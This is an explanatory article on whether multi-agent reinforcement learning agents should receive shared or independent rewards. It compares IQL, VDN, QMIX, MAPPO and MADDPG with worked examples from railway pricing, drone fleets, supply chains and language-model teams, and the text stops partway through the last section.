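# Shared and Independent Rewards in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: Fairness and Feasibility

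## What is a shared reward, and what is an independent one?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. After each action, an agent receives a number, called the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect higher rewards in future. The people who build the system choose what the reward measures. With several agents, it can measure either the agent's own result or the result of the whole group.

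Suppose two railway operators sell tickets on the same line, and each lets a learning agent set its fares. Every day the agent moves prices up or down and then sees how many seats it has sold. The obvious reward for each agent is its own company's profit, but a designer with access to both companies could instead give each agent their combined profit. An agent rewarded with its own company's profit gains by undercutting the other operator and taking its passengers. If the reward is combined profit, a passenger who merely changes trains adds nothing to it, and one who changes trains for a cheaper ticket lowers it for both agents.

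An agent with an independent reward receives only its own result. With a shared reward, every agent receives the same number, usually the sum or mean of all the individual results. Villarrubia-Martin, Rodriguez-Benitez and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Pricing in High-Speed Railways Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pricing agents both ways in a simulated network. They reported that the shared reward gave the highest total profit among separately acting agents and the most equal profits, but called it impractical for real operators because the law restricts price coordination.

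### The Markov game

The basic vocabulary is that of Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a standard textbook. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing: given what the agent observes, the policy assigns a probability to each available action. One run of the environment from start to finish is an episode, which in the railway simulator covers five or seven days of ticket sales. Over an episode the agent collects a return, the sum of its rewards, in which later rewards usually count for less:

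$$u_i = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_i^t$$

Here $r_i^t$ is the reward of agent $i$ at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. An agent learns to maximize its expected return rather than its next reward, so a pricing agent may earn more by turning away cheap bookings today if better-paying passengers will come tomorrow.

A Markov game, also known as a stochastic game, puts several such agents into one model. It consists of:

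- a set of agents, numbered 1 to $n$;
- a set of states $S$ in which the environment can be;
- for each agent, a set of actions $A_i$;
- a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that state $s$ gives way to state $s'$ when the agents together take the joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$;
- for each agent, a reward function $R_i(s, a, s')$.

At every step, all agents act at the same time, the environment moves to a new state, and each agent receives a reward from its own reward function. In the railway game, an action raises or lowers a fare by up to 25 per cent. Each agent sees every company's fares but only its own company's ticket sales, so the game is partially observable.

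Every $R_i$ takes the whole joint action as its input, so other agents can affect an independent reward. For example, an operator's own profit is an independent reward even though it depends heavily on what its rival charges. "Independent" means that the reward measures the agent's own result.

The definition doesn't specify how the reward functions relate to each other. If they are identical, so that $R_1 = R_2 = \dots = R_n$, the game is fully cooperative, or common-reward. If they always add up to a constant, one agent's gain is another's loss and the game is fully competitive. All other games are general-sum, or mixed, including the railway game with independent rewards. A designer can make any general-sum game fully cooperative by replacing each $R_i$ with the sum $\sum_j R_j$. The same policies maximise the mean, since it is just the sum divided by $n$.

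Replacing independent rewards with their sum can reverse an agent's best choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs that Albrecht and colleagues use, two players each receive −1 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 0 and the other player −5. With independent rewards, defecting is better whatever the other player does (0 against −1, or −3 against −5), so both defect and receive −3. If each player instead receives the sum of the two rewards, mutual cooperation gives each −2, a single defection −5, and mutual defection −6, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. If "cooperate" stands for keeping fares up and "defect" for undercutting, the game is a simple version of the railway problem. But the passengers are not players, so neither player's reward includes what passengers lose when fares stay up.

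The choice between shared and independent rewards can matter even when agents are not in open conflict. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes two agents that gather resources from a field and receive a small penalty for every step until the field is empty. With a shared reward, the best plan is to split the field and finish quickly. With independent rewards, an agent can gain by going first for the resource nearest to the other agent, even though clearing the field then takes longer.

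### Whose result counts, and who sees what

The choice of reward is separate from the choice of training method, but the two are easily confused, partly because the word "independent" is used for both. In independent learning, each agent updates its policy from its own observations, actions and rewards, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Centralised training uses information from all agents, even if each later acts only on its own observations. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it broadly, as training that uses any information or coordination the agents will lack once they act for themselves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes centralised training with decentralised execution as a design principle that many algorithms follow.

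Maisonhaute and colleagues treat the reward and the mode of training as two distinct modules of a system, and complain that published work often leaves one of them unstated. Some papers mention a "cooperative reward", for instance, without making clear whether all agents receive the same one. Crossing the two choices gives four combinations:

| | Independent learning | Centralised training |
|---|---|---|
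| Shared reward | Independent learners that each receive the team's reward | VDN on the operators' total profit |
| Independent reward | IQL on each operator's own profit | MADDPG on each operator's own profit, with a critic that sees all agents |

The top-left cell, where agents learn alone but for the team, is common in practice. *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) surveys methods in which no agent receives information from the others, during or after training, while each tries to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (2020), Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues trained agents this way for cooperative battles in a video game.

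*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) introduced value-decomposition networks (VDN) for teams with a single joint reward. VDN learns the value of the team's joint action as a sum of separate values, one per agent, and after learning, each agent acts on its own part of the sum. In independent Q-learning (IQL), each agent estimates the return from its own actions and ignores the other agents. Villarrubia-Martin and colleagues used versions of both based on the same single-agent algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), and called them VDN-SAC and IQL-SAC.

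MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) fills the remaining cell, and it shows most clearly that agents trained centrally need not share a goal. In *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) gave each agent an actor, which chooses actions from the agent's own observations, and a critic, which scores those actions during training using information about all the agents' actions. Because each agent has its own critic, the agents can have any rewards, including directly opposed ones.

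The two choices are partly linked. VDN needs a shared reward because it works by splitting a single total. The extreme form of centralisation, in which one policy picks the actions of all agents, also needs a shared reward because a single learner must have a single number to maximise. Albrecht and colleagues suggest the sum of the individual rewards if the aim is the welfare of the group. For railways, this form of centralisation would be a monopolist who sets every fare on the network. MADDPG can work with either kind of reward.

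Comparing VDN on total profit with IQL on own profit changes both the reward and the mode of training. If VDN does better, the cause may be the shared reward, the centralised training, or both together. Independent learners on total profit would help to separate these explanations, but Villarrubia-Martin and colleagues did not include them.

For real companies, both choices also affect what each firm learns about the others. To give every agent the total, someone has to collect all the profits and report the sum. With only two firms, each can then subtract its own profit to find the other's, even in the top-left cell, where the agents otherwise exchange nothing. MADDPG keeps the profits separate, but in its usual form it gives each critic the observations of all agents. In the railway game, those would include the ticket sales that operators hide from each other. Lowe and colleagues consider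 such knowledge a mild assumption when training takes place in simulation, but it is a strong one between competitors in a market. They also offer a variant in which each agent estimates the others' policies from their behaviour.

### What "cooperative" can mean

In this literature, "cooperative" may describe a task, a reward or a way of behaving, and a system can be cooperative in one of these senses without the others. Albrecht and colleagues use a foraging game in which every robot and every item has a level, and robots can pick up an item only if their combined levels are at least as high as the item's. The task is cooperative because some items take two robots. But in Albrecht and colleagues' implementation, only the robots that help collect an item are rewarded for it, so robots have reason to work together on items that take two and to compete for items that one can collect alone.

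A shared reward does not guarantee that every agent contributes. Sunehag and colleagues found that under fully centralised control, one agent sometimes did all the work while the other stayed idle, because the idle agent's attempts to learn got in the way of the first and lowered the team's reward. Helpful behaviour can also appear without a shared reward. Self-driving cars that are each rewarded for a short journey can learn to keep out of each other's way, since a collision lowers the reward of both.

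Competing railway operators are in a mixed-motive setting. Suppose one company runs trains from A to B and another from B to C. A passenger who travels from A to C this way needs both trains, and the simulator excludes the whole journey if either is full. A lower fare on one leg brings passengers to the other. When the two companies run rival services on the same route, a lower fare at one takes passengers from the other. The same two firms can be in both positions on the same day. Their total revenue isn't fixed, because passengers who find every journey too expensive or inconvenient stay at home. Even when their trains connect, each firm keeps the money from its own leg and would prefer the other to cut its price, so they are not a team.

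### Reward and money

A reward exists only inside training, so sharing it moves no money between companies. If one operator takes in €900 in a day and the other €100, a shared reward gives both agents 1,000, or 500 if the designer uses the mean, but the companies' accounts still show €900 and €100. To share the money as well, the firms would need profit pooling, an agreement to combine their profits and divide them by a set rule.

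Villarrubia-Martin and colleagues measured equality by the operators' profits at the end of an episode, not by the agents' returns. Agents with a shared reward always have equal returns, whatever each company earns, so equal returns would not have shown that the companies fared equally. Profits can be very unequal even when rewards are identical. If one operator gives up a route to the other and their combined profit rises, both agents' rewards rise while the first operator's earnings fall.

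Even an independent reward is not quite the money a firm keeps. In the railway study the reward for a day is the increase in the operator's profit since the day before, but the model leaves out the cost of running trains, so "profit" there means revenue. The training procedure also rescales each reward $r_t$ by the running mean $\mu_t$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$ of the rewards so far:

$$\hat{r}_t = \frac{r_t - \mu_t}{\sqrt{\sigma_t^2 + \epsilon}}$$

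where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the division stable. Such rescaling is routine and helps learning along. After it, a reward of zero stands for an average day and not for an empty till.

A designer choosing between a shared reward and an independent one therefore needs to know how much the agents earn in total; how evenly that money is divided between their owners; what happens to outsiders such as passengers, whose interests are not part of any agent's reward; and whether competing firms could lawfully train their agents with the chosen reward. The agents' rewards do not settle these questions, and a result that is good by one measure may be bad by another. For example, two operators can earn equal profits by both charging high fares, which is fair between the operators but bad for passengers.

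## How do value decomposition and independent learning train their agents?

Independent Q-learning (IQL) and value-decomposition networks (VDN) both build on Q-learning. A Q-learning agent learns from experience to estimate $Q(s, a)$, the return it can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the best actions from then on. Once the estimates are accurate, the agent only has to pick the action with the highest estimate. Agents learn these estimates separately under IQL and jointly under VDN.

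### Independent Q-learning

Albrecht and colleagues present IQL as a loop that every agent runs separately. At each step, agent $i$

1. observes the current state $s^t$;
2. picks a random action with a small probability, so that it keeps trying unfamiliar actions, and otherwise picks the action with the highest $Q_i(s^t, a_i)$;
3. receives its reward $r_i^t$ and observes the next state $s^{t+1}$;
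4. corrects its estimate for the action it has just taken.

The correction is

$$Q_i(s^t, a_i^t) \leftarrow Q_i(s^t, a_i^t) + \alpha \left[ r_i^t + \gamma \max_{a_i'} Q_i(s^{t+1}, a_i') - Q_i(s^t, a_i^t) \right]$$

The target is the sum of the first two terms in the brackets, the reward just received and the discounted value of the best next action. Subtracting the old estimate from the target gives the error. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the error that the agent corrects in each update. For a pricing agent, the target is today's profit plus the most it currently expects to earn from tomorrow onwards, so it can learn something about today's fare before the trains leave.

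A table with an entry for every state and action works only in small problems. Albrecht and colleagues count 42,602 states in a foraging game with two robots and two items on an 11-by-11 grid, and about five billion on a 15-by-15 grid where starting positions and levels vary. For larger problems, a neural network replaces the table. It takes in the agent's observations so far, $h_i$, and outputs one value per action. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared error.

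Two additions keep training stable. A replay buffer stores past experience, and the agent learns from random batches of it. A target network is a copy of the main network that the agent updates only occasionally. It supplies the value of the next action, so the learning target doesn't shift every time the main network is updated.

### Non-stationarity

The other agents appear nowhere in the IQL update. Their behaviour is hidden in the environment, in the chances of moving from one state to the next as agent $i$ experiences them:

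$$T_i(s^{t+1} \mid s^t, a_i^t) = \sum_{a_{-i}} T(s^{t+1} \mid s^t, a_i^t, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s^t)$$

Here $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of all agents except $i$, and $\pi_j$ for the policy of agent $j$. The formula averages over the other agents' possible actions, weighted by their current probabilities. As those agents learn, their policies change, so $T_i$ changes even if the true transition function $T$ stays the same, a problem called non-stationarity. In the railway case, a fare cut may fill a train while the rival's price is high but bring in little once the rival has learned to match it. The first agent's estimate of the value of a fare cut is then wrong, even though passengers and timetables have not changed.

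Even when an opponent's policy is fixed, an IQL agent averages together outcomes that would be useful to separate by the opponent's action. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of a Rock-Paper-Scissors player who chooses rock twice, beating scissors (+1) and losing to paper (−1). If the player learns a single value for rock, the results average to 0, whereas learning a value for each pair of player and opponent actions records both results correctly.

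Single-agent Q-learning is proven to converge on the right values under certain conditions. In *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) note that IQL loses this guarantee, even with unlimited exploration, but call it a surprisingly strong baseline in practice. Failing to converge does not always hurt the learners. Albrecht and colleagues describe an analysis of an idealised IQL with vanishingly small learning steps, in which two agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma can fluctuate chaotically without settling and still earn more on average than if both defected.

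Replay buffers make the problem worse, because they hold experience gathered against older versions of the other agents. An agent may keep learning from a time when its fare cut worked. A small buffer helps, since old experience drops out sooner. Agents can also store with each experience how likely every agent was to act as it did, and reweight the experience as policies change, but then they have to reveal their policies to each other and the learning is no longer independent. Hysteretic Q-learning lowers estimates more slowly than it raises them, on the assumption that a bad result may be due to a teammate's exploration. Lowe and colleagues note that such methods assume the other agents are acting for the common good, so they are not generally suited to competitors.

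### Value-decomposition networks

A team could avoid much of this trouble by learning a value for every joint action, but the number of joint actions explodes. If ten agents each choose among five fare changes, there are $5^{10}$, or nearly ten million, combinations. VDN assumes that the team value is a sum in which each term depends on one agent's observations and action:

$$Q_{tot}(h, a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(h_i, a_i)$$

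The ten agents then need only 50 values between them in any given situation. Training follows the same pattern as in IQL, with one target and one error for the whole team. The target is the team's total reward $r$ plus the discounted sum of each agent's best next value, and the error is the target minus the current sum:

$$\delta = r + \gamma \sum_{i} \max_{a_i'} Q_i(h_i', a_i') - \sum_{i} Q_i(h_i, a_i)$$

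Training then reduces $\delta^2$. Since every $Q_i$ enters the sum with a weight of one, the derivative of $\delta^2$ with respect to each one is $-2\delta$ (treating the target as fixed, as Q-learning does). Every agent's network therefore receives the same error, whatever its own firm earned that day. Sunehag and colleagues describe the components as learned implicitly, because no agent has its own reward to learn from.

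The sum also lets the agents act separately. Suppose that a joint action has the highest possible team value, but one agent could switch to an action with a higher component. The switch would leave every other term unchanged and raise the total, which contradicts the assumption that the total was already at its highest. So in the best joint action, every agent takes an action that is best by its own component. Conversely, if every term is as large as it can be, no other joint action can have a larger sum. In symbols,

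$$\max_{a} \sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i) = \sum_i \max_{a_i} Q_i(h_i, a_i)$$

Albrecht and colleagues call this match between individual and joint choices the individual-global-max property. Because of it, the training target takes little computation, as the algorithm does not have to search through the ten million combinations. After training, each agent keeps its own network and uses it alone, as *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) describes, so no central controller is needed. But the agents maximise the *estimated* team value, and if the true value is not close to a sum, they can choose a poor joint action.

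Villarrubia-Martin and colleagues used soft actor-critic versions, in which a separate network, the actor, learns to choose actions in place of the explicit maximum. The total is still a sum, so an actor that raises its own component while the others stay fixed raises the total by the same amount.

### One update, worked through

Suppose two pricing agents earn 8 and 2 on the same day. The discount factor is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.1. Each agent's current value for the action it took is 12, and its best value for the next day is 10. Both methods start from these numbers so that their updates can be compared.

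| | IQL, agent 1 | IQL, agent 2 | VDN, team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Discounted best next value | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Target | 17 | 11 | 28 |
| Old estimate | 12 | 12 | 12 + 12 = 24 |
| Error | +5 | −1 | +4 |
| New estimate | 12.5 | 11.9 | 12.4 + 12.4 = 24.8 |

Under IQL, agent 1 raises its estimate and becomes more likely to repeat its action, while agent 2 lowers its estimate because it earned slightly less than expected. Under VDN, both agents raise their components by 0.4 because the team earned more than expected, even though agent 2 earned only 2. The VDN update would have been the same if agent 1 had earned 2 and agent 2 had earned 8.

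VDN needs many updates to separate the two agents' contributions. Suppose the total is 10 whenever agent 1 holds its fare and 6 whenever it cuts, regardless of what agent 2 does. Both agents' components rise when the total is 10 and fall when it is 6. If agent 2's choices are unrelated to agent 1's, each of agent 2's actions meets the two totals equally often, so none ends up with a higher value than the others. Agent 1 gets the higher total only when it holds, so the gap between its two values grows towards 4.

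Independent learners that each receive the total of 10 would keep separate forecasts of the whole team's return, and the two forecasts would never be added up. When the total rises because of something agent 1 did, agent 2 has no other component to account for the increase and may attribute it to its own action. Sunehag and colleagues call such rewards spurious, and designed VDN to avoid them.

### Why a component is not a profit forecast

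An IQL agent that trains on its firm's profit learns to forecast that profit, and the firm can check the forecast against its accounts. The firm can't check a VDN component this way, because training fits only the sum of the agents' values. If 100 were added to every value of agent 1 and subtracted from every value of agent 2, the sum, the error and both agents' preferred actions would stay the same.

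A small game in Albrecht and colleagues' textbook illustrates this. Two agents each choose A or B, and the team receives 1 if both choose A, 5 if only one chooses B, and 9 if both choose B. One exact split gives agent 1 values of 1 for A and 5 for B, and agent 2 values of 0 and 4. VDN learned another split, with 0.88 and 4.88 for agent 1, and 0.12 and 4.12 for agent 2. In both splits, B is worth 4 more than A to each agent, and the team's rewards determine only this difference. With richer observations, the split can vary even more, because the amount moved from one agent's component to the other's can depend on anything both agents observe. In the railway game, that includes every company's fares.

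In VDN, the differences between an agent's values for its actions reflect the operators' combined profit, not the agent's own. Suppose that a fare cut earns one operator 3 more and loses its rival 4, whatever the rival charges. An IQL agent trained on its own profit learns to value the cut at 3 more than holding the fare. In VDN, the same agent learns to value the cut at 1 less than holding, because the cut lowers combined profit by 1.

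For this reason Rashid and colleagues say that a component is strictly a utility function, not a value function, since it does not estimate an expected return by itself. *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (2023) describes VDN as giving each agent credit according to how well its state and action predict the *global* return. An operator with small revenues could therefore have a component that varies widely, if its observations predict demand across the network well.

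VDN's components can still track individual results. Sunehag and colleagues plotted them for a game in which two players fetch objects for their team, earning 3 points for a pick-up and 5 for a delivery. Each player's component mostly rose before that player scored, although the reward didn't show who had scored. But each of those points came from one player's action, whereas a railway operator's sales depend directly on its rival's price. It would therefore be a mistake to treat VDN's components as each firm's earnings or use them to divide up money.

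### QMIX

QMIX, which Rashid and colleagues introduced, relaxes the assumption that the team value is a plain sum. It feeds the agents' components into a further neural network, the mixing network, which combines them into the team value. The combination can be curved, but it has to be monotonic:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \geq 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

Raising one agent's component then never lowers the team value, so each agent can still choose its action alone. QMIX enforces the condition by keeping the mixing network's weights from going negative. A second network sets those weights from the full state of the environment, so one agent's component can count for more in some states than in others. VDN is the special case in which every component has a weight of one. As in VDN, a single error from the shared reward trains all the networks, and the mixing network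 is not needed after training.

Two examples from Rashid and colleagues show what QMIX can and cannot represent. In the first, the team receives 0 if both agents choose A, 1 if only one chooses B, and 8 if both do. No sum fits these payoffs, because if one switch to B adds 1, two switches would have to add 2. A monotonic function does fit, since B is the better choice for each agent whatever the other does. The second example changes only the payoff for both choosing A, from 0 to 2. Each agent now does better by matching the other's choice. A component can rank an agent's actions in only one order, so QMIX cannot represent these payoffs exactly.

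Pricing can produce the second pattern. On the connecting journey from A to C, a fare cut on the first leg may bring in passengers only if the second operator cuts its fare on the same day. Each operator's best fare then depends on the other's current fare.

QMIX can find the best joint action even when its fit is inexact, as it did in the second example. But Albrecht and colleagues found that it settled on a joint action worth 6 in a harder game with three actions per agent. The best joint action in that game was worth 11, but a deviation by either agent could lose the team 30. Partial observability adds another limit, because an agent that cannot tell two states apart has to rank its actions in the same order in both.

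### Policy-gradient methods

The methods so far learn values and derive actions from them. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making actions more likely if they turned out better than the agent's average in that situation. The size of that difference is called the advantage, $\hat{A}$, and a critic usually helps to estimate it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) also discourages sudden changes. Kapoor, Freed and colleagues (2024), in *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization*, give its objective, which the agent maximises, as

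$$L = \hat{\mathbb{E}} \left[ \min \left( \rho_t \hat{A}_t, \; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1 - c, 1 + c) \, \hat{A}_t \right) \right]$$

where $\rho_t$ is the new probability of the action divided by its old probability, and $c$ is a small number. If $c$ is 0.2, an action with a positive advantage brings no further gain once its probability has risen by 20 per cent.

**Independent PPO** is the counterpart of IQL. Each agent has its own policy and critic, which use only that agent's observations and rewards. The other agents still change as it learns, but PPO trains on fresh experience instead of a replay buffer, so the agent does not keep learning from their outdated behaviour.

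**MAPPO**, or multi-agent PPO, gives the critic more information. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) describes a centralised critic that receives the global state and the reward and helps update every agent's policy. When the agents are trained to maximise the group's total reward, Kapoor and colleagues show that the update for agent $i$ contains a sum of advantages, $\sum_j \hat{A}_{ij}$, each estimating how agent $i$'s action affected agent $j$'s future rewards. An operator's agent would become less likely to repeat a fare cut that earned its own firm 3 and cost the rival 4.

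**MADDPG** trains a separate centralised critic for each agent $i$ towards the target

$$y_i = r_i + \gamma \, Q_i(x', a_1', \dots, a_n')$$

where $x'$ contains at least the next observations of all agents, and $a_1', \dots, a_n'$ are the actions that slowly updated copies of their policies would choose there. With earnings of 8 and 2, one critic learns from the 8 and the other from the 2, as under IQL. Lowe and colleagues give a main reason for showing both critics everyone's actions: once the actions of all agents are known, the chances of reaching each next state no longer depend on the policies behind those actions, so the environment is stationary even while the agents learn. Each actor then shifts its action in whichever direction its critic rates higher.

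### What each method needs from the other agents

After training, an agent from any of these methods can act on its own observations alone. The differences lie in what training requires.

| Method | Reward it can use | What training needs from the other agents |
|---|---|---|
| IQL | Own or shared | Nothing with own reward; the total with a shared one |
| Independent PPO | Own or shared | Nothing with own reward; the total with a shared one |
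| VDN | Shared | The total reward, and each agent's values for its current action and its best next action |
| QMIX | Shared | The same as VDN, plus the full state of the environment |
| MAPPO | Usually shared | The global state and the total reward |
| MADDPG | Own or shared | All observations and actions, and the others' policies or estimates of them |

The entry for VDN lists the minimum that agents must share. The usual implementation puts all agents' observations and actions into one shared replay buffer, but the calculation needs only a few numbers from each agent. Rashid and colleagues make a similar point about QMIX: where communication is limited, the mixing network can collect values from the agents and send back corrections. Two operators could in principle train with VDN through a similar intermediary without handing over their booking records, though they would have to replay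 the same days at the same time. The arrangement may still be a problem under competition law.

Agents trained by independent learning may still share data. Researchers often speed up learning by giving all agents the same network weights, with a label for each agent where the agents need to behave differently. Albrecht and colleagues shared networks when they compared a deep version of IQL with VDN and QMIX, so even the IQL agents learned from each other's experience. Competing firms that wanted truly independent learning would need separate networks as well as separate rewards.

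A trained VDN agent needs nothing from its rival while its policy is frozen. If it keeps learning in the market, it again needs the combined profit after every day of sales.

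## Which of the two produces more capable agents?

Researchers usually judge a group of agents by what the group achieves, such as its total profit or the share of missions it completes. A shared reward measures exactly that, so agents trained on it start with an advantage. But they sometimes do worse than agents rewarded only for their own results, because a shared reward mixes each agent's effect with everyone else's, which makes it noisy. An independent reward is less noisy but leaves out an agent's effect on the others.

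### Credit assignment and noise

Credit assignment means working out how much each agent's action contributed to a joint result. An agent with a shared reward has to do this by trial and error, and this gets harder as the group grows.

Suppose that the results of $N$ agents, $r_1, \dots, r_N$, vary independently, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and that agent $i$'s action affects only $r_i$. Variances of independent quantities add up, so the variance of the shared reward is

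$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_{j} r_j\Big) = \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{from agent } i} + \underbrace{(N-1)\,\sigma^2}_{\text{from the others}}$$

The second term does not depend on agent $i$, but it is in every reward that agent $i$ learns from. Using the mean instead of the sum does not help, because it shrinks the agent's own effect and the noise by the same factor.

With $N$ agents, a shared reward requires $N$ times as many trials as an independent one to compare two actions with the same precision. If an agent tries each action $m$ times, the difference between the average rewards has a variance of $2\sigma^2/m$ with an independent reward and $2N\sigma^2/m$ with a shared one. For example, if there are ten agents whose results have a standard deviation of 10, and one action is better by 3, an agent needs about 89 trials of each action with an independent reward and about 889 with a shared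 one for that difference to reach twice its standard error.

Real results are rarely independent. A holiday that lifts every operator's sales adds more noise than the formula predicts. Competitors' results can also move in opposite directions, and if most passengers switch between two operators, the total can be steadier than either firm's own profit. If each firm's profit has variance $\sigma^2$ and the correlation between them is $\rho$, the variance of the total is $2\sigma^2(1+\rho)$, which is smaller than $\sigma^2$ when $\rho$ is below −0.5.

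Value decomposition and centralised critics reduce the noise by accounting for the part of the total reward that can be predicted from the other agents' observations and actions, but they don't remove the variation due to chance in those agents' results.

### Free riding

When agents share a reward, an agent that does nothing receives as much as the agents that did the work. Such spurious rewards can teach it to stay idle instead of learning the task.

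People free ride for a different reason. They bear the burden of their effort alone, while everyone enjoys the benefit. An agent whose reward is fully shared has no such private burden to avoid. If its work uses energy and the reward penalizes energy use, that penalty lowers the whole team's reward, so staying idle raises the agent's reward only when it raises the team's. Free riding in the economist's sense therefore requires at least part of the reward to be independent.

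### What an independent reward leaves out

Independent rewards have the opposite fault. An agent has no reason to help the others or avoid harming them unless the consequences come back to it. In the earlier example, where a fare cut earned one operator 3 and cost its rival 4, the first operator's agent learned only from its own operator's gain of 3.

Longer training does not correct this. It averages out noise, but it cannot add an effect that the reward omits, so more data only makes the agent more certain of the 3. Which reward gives the better group result therefore depends on whether the omitted effects are large compared with the noise that remains after as much training as the designer can run.

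### The StarCraft comparisons

Researchers worried about noise built methods for credit assignment, including value decomposition and counterfactual baselines, which compare the team's result with an estimate of what it would have been had one agent acted differently. Later experiments with cooperative battles in the video game StarCraft cast doubt on how necessary such methods were. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) recount in *Avalon-M1* that independent PPO trained on the team reward alone matched these methods in work by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues in 2020 and by Yu and colleagues in 2022.

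All the methods in these comparisons learned from a shared reward, so the results don't show how independent rewards would have performed. They do suggest that the noise in a shared reward is sometimes small enough to ignore.

### Drones: independent rewards pull ahead

Independent rewards outperformed shared rewards most clearly in a simulation of drones. Li and Li (2026), in *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks*, gave a fleet tasks scattered over a grid, such as inspecting wind turbines. A mission succeeds if the drones finish every task and all have enough battery left to fly home. Each drone has its own deep Q-network, the neural-network form of Q-learning. In one version, all drones receive the same reward. In the other, they act one after another within each time step, and each receives a reward for the progress its own move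 produced.

On a 5-by-5 grid with between two and ten drones, and as many tasks as drones, shared and individual rewards led to similar success rates, but drones with individual rewards needed fewer steps. Li and Li then enlarged the grid to 8 by 8 and the fleet from 10 drones to 26, which kept the density of tasks roughly constant. The success rate stayed close to 100 per cent with individual rewards but dropped drastically with a shared reward, and training with the shared reward failed to converge on the larger grids.

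The variance calculation predicts this pattern, but the number of drones may not be the only cause. The grid grew with the fleet, so the drones also had more ground to cover. On the small grid, where only the numbers of drones and tasks changed, the shared-reward teams improved as they grew from two drones to ten. Li and Li explain that drones find tasks more often on a crowded grid, so they receive useful rewards more often and learn faster. That gain evidently outweighed the extra noise.

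The "individual" reward was also partly a team reward. A drone received a bonus for its remaining battery only if the whole mission succeeded, so it had a reason to make sure the others' tasks got done. And the task suits individual rewards unusually well, since one identifiable drone does each step of work on a turbine.

### Supply chains: independent rewards fall behind

Companies in a supply chain are harder to separate. *An Analysis of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Inventory Control Systems* (Mousa, van de Berg and colleagues, 2023) simulates chains in which an agent at each company decides how much stock to order from its supplier. Each company earns money from sales and pays for orders, storage and unfilled demand. One company's order is its supplier's demand, so a shortage at one stage can spread to every stage below it.

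Mousa and colleagues trained three versions of PPO in a supply chain of four companies, using the mean of all the companies' profits as a shared reward. They earned between 439 and 463 per episode, compared with 477 for a single agent controlling the whole chain and 619 for a planner given all future demand in advance. With independent rewards, training became unstable and total profit fell significantly, both in this chain and in one that branches to several retailers.

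The size of the drop depended on how the agents trained. Fully separate PPO agents lost the most. MAPPO also lost a lot, especially in the four-company chain, although each agent's critic could use everyone's observations and actions. Better information about the others evidently did not make up for a reward that left out their profits. PPO agents that all shared one network lost the least. Mousa and colleagues suggest that sharing a network increases coordination, because the network has to find a policy that earns rewards for every company.

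Later supply-chain studies have more mixed results. In *Collaborating in a competitive world*, Wang, Wang and Sobey (2025) considered profit sharing unrealistic for most companies. As a partial substitute, they rewarded a factory and a retailer each for its own profit, minus a penalty whenever the other ran out of stock. The penalty changed the agents' behaviour only a little. The paper also cites a 2022 study by Liu and colleagues with an adjustable mix of individual and group reward, in which more selfish agents performed better, the opposite of what Mousa and colleagues found.

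Joint control made a far larger difference than the penalty. When customer demand was low, a single policy running both companies earned 2,385 per episode, compared with 224 for two separate agents trained with the same algorithm. Wang and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to higher prices. In their model, customers buy the same amount whatever the price, so part of the better performance comes from charging more.

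A follow-up, *Sharing is caring* (Wang, Wang and Sobey, 2026), reduced the penalty, fixed the prices and let the factory report its stock to the retailer. The table gives the two companies' total, averaged over ten runs and adjusted for the penalties to make the columns comparable.

| Customer demand | Factory's report to the retailer | Own profit only | Own profit minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
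| High | None | 1,323 | 1,262 |
| High | Truthful | 1,317 | 1,195 |
| Low | None | −52 | 8 |
| Low | Truthful | −119 | 22 |

The penalty lowered the total when demand was high and raised it when demand was low, and truthful reports roughly doubled both effects. Wang and colleagues argue that high demand leaves the companies little room to change their strategy. Another possible reason is that the penalty targets one kind of harm instead of giving each firm a share of the other's profit, so an agent can avoid it by ordering or stocking in ways that cost the pair more than they save. These results are therefore evidence about partial sharing and do not overturn the result for a full shared reward.

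### Teams of language models

The same choice arises when several copies of a language model work on one problem. Training makes the tokens, or small pieces of text, from a model's successful attempts more likely. With a team, developers must choose whether to give every member's tokens the same credit.

Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, tested this directly. They trained teams of four copies of a small model that could send each other messages whenever they chose. The team's reward was

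$$R = S\left(1 - 0.25 \cdot \frac{\text{tokens used}}{\text{tokens allowed}}\right)$$

where $S$ is 1 if at least one agent reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The reward is thus the team's best result, minus a charge for length. Jha and colleagues avoided a sum because it would have made a team worth more merely for being larger. Eight teams attempted each problem, and every token that a team wrote received the same advantage:

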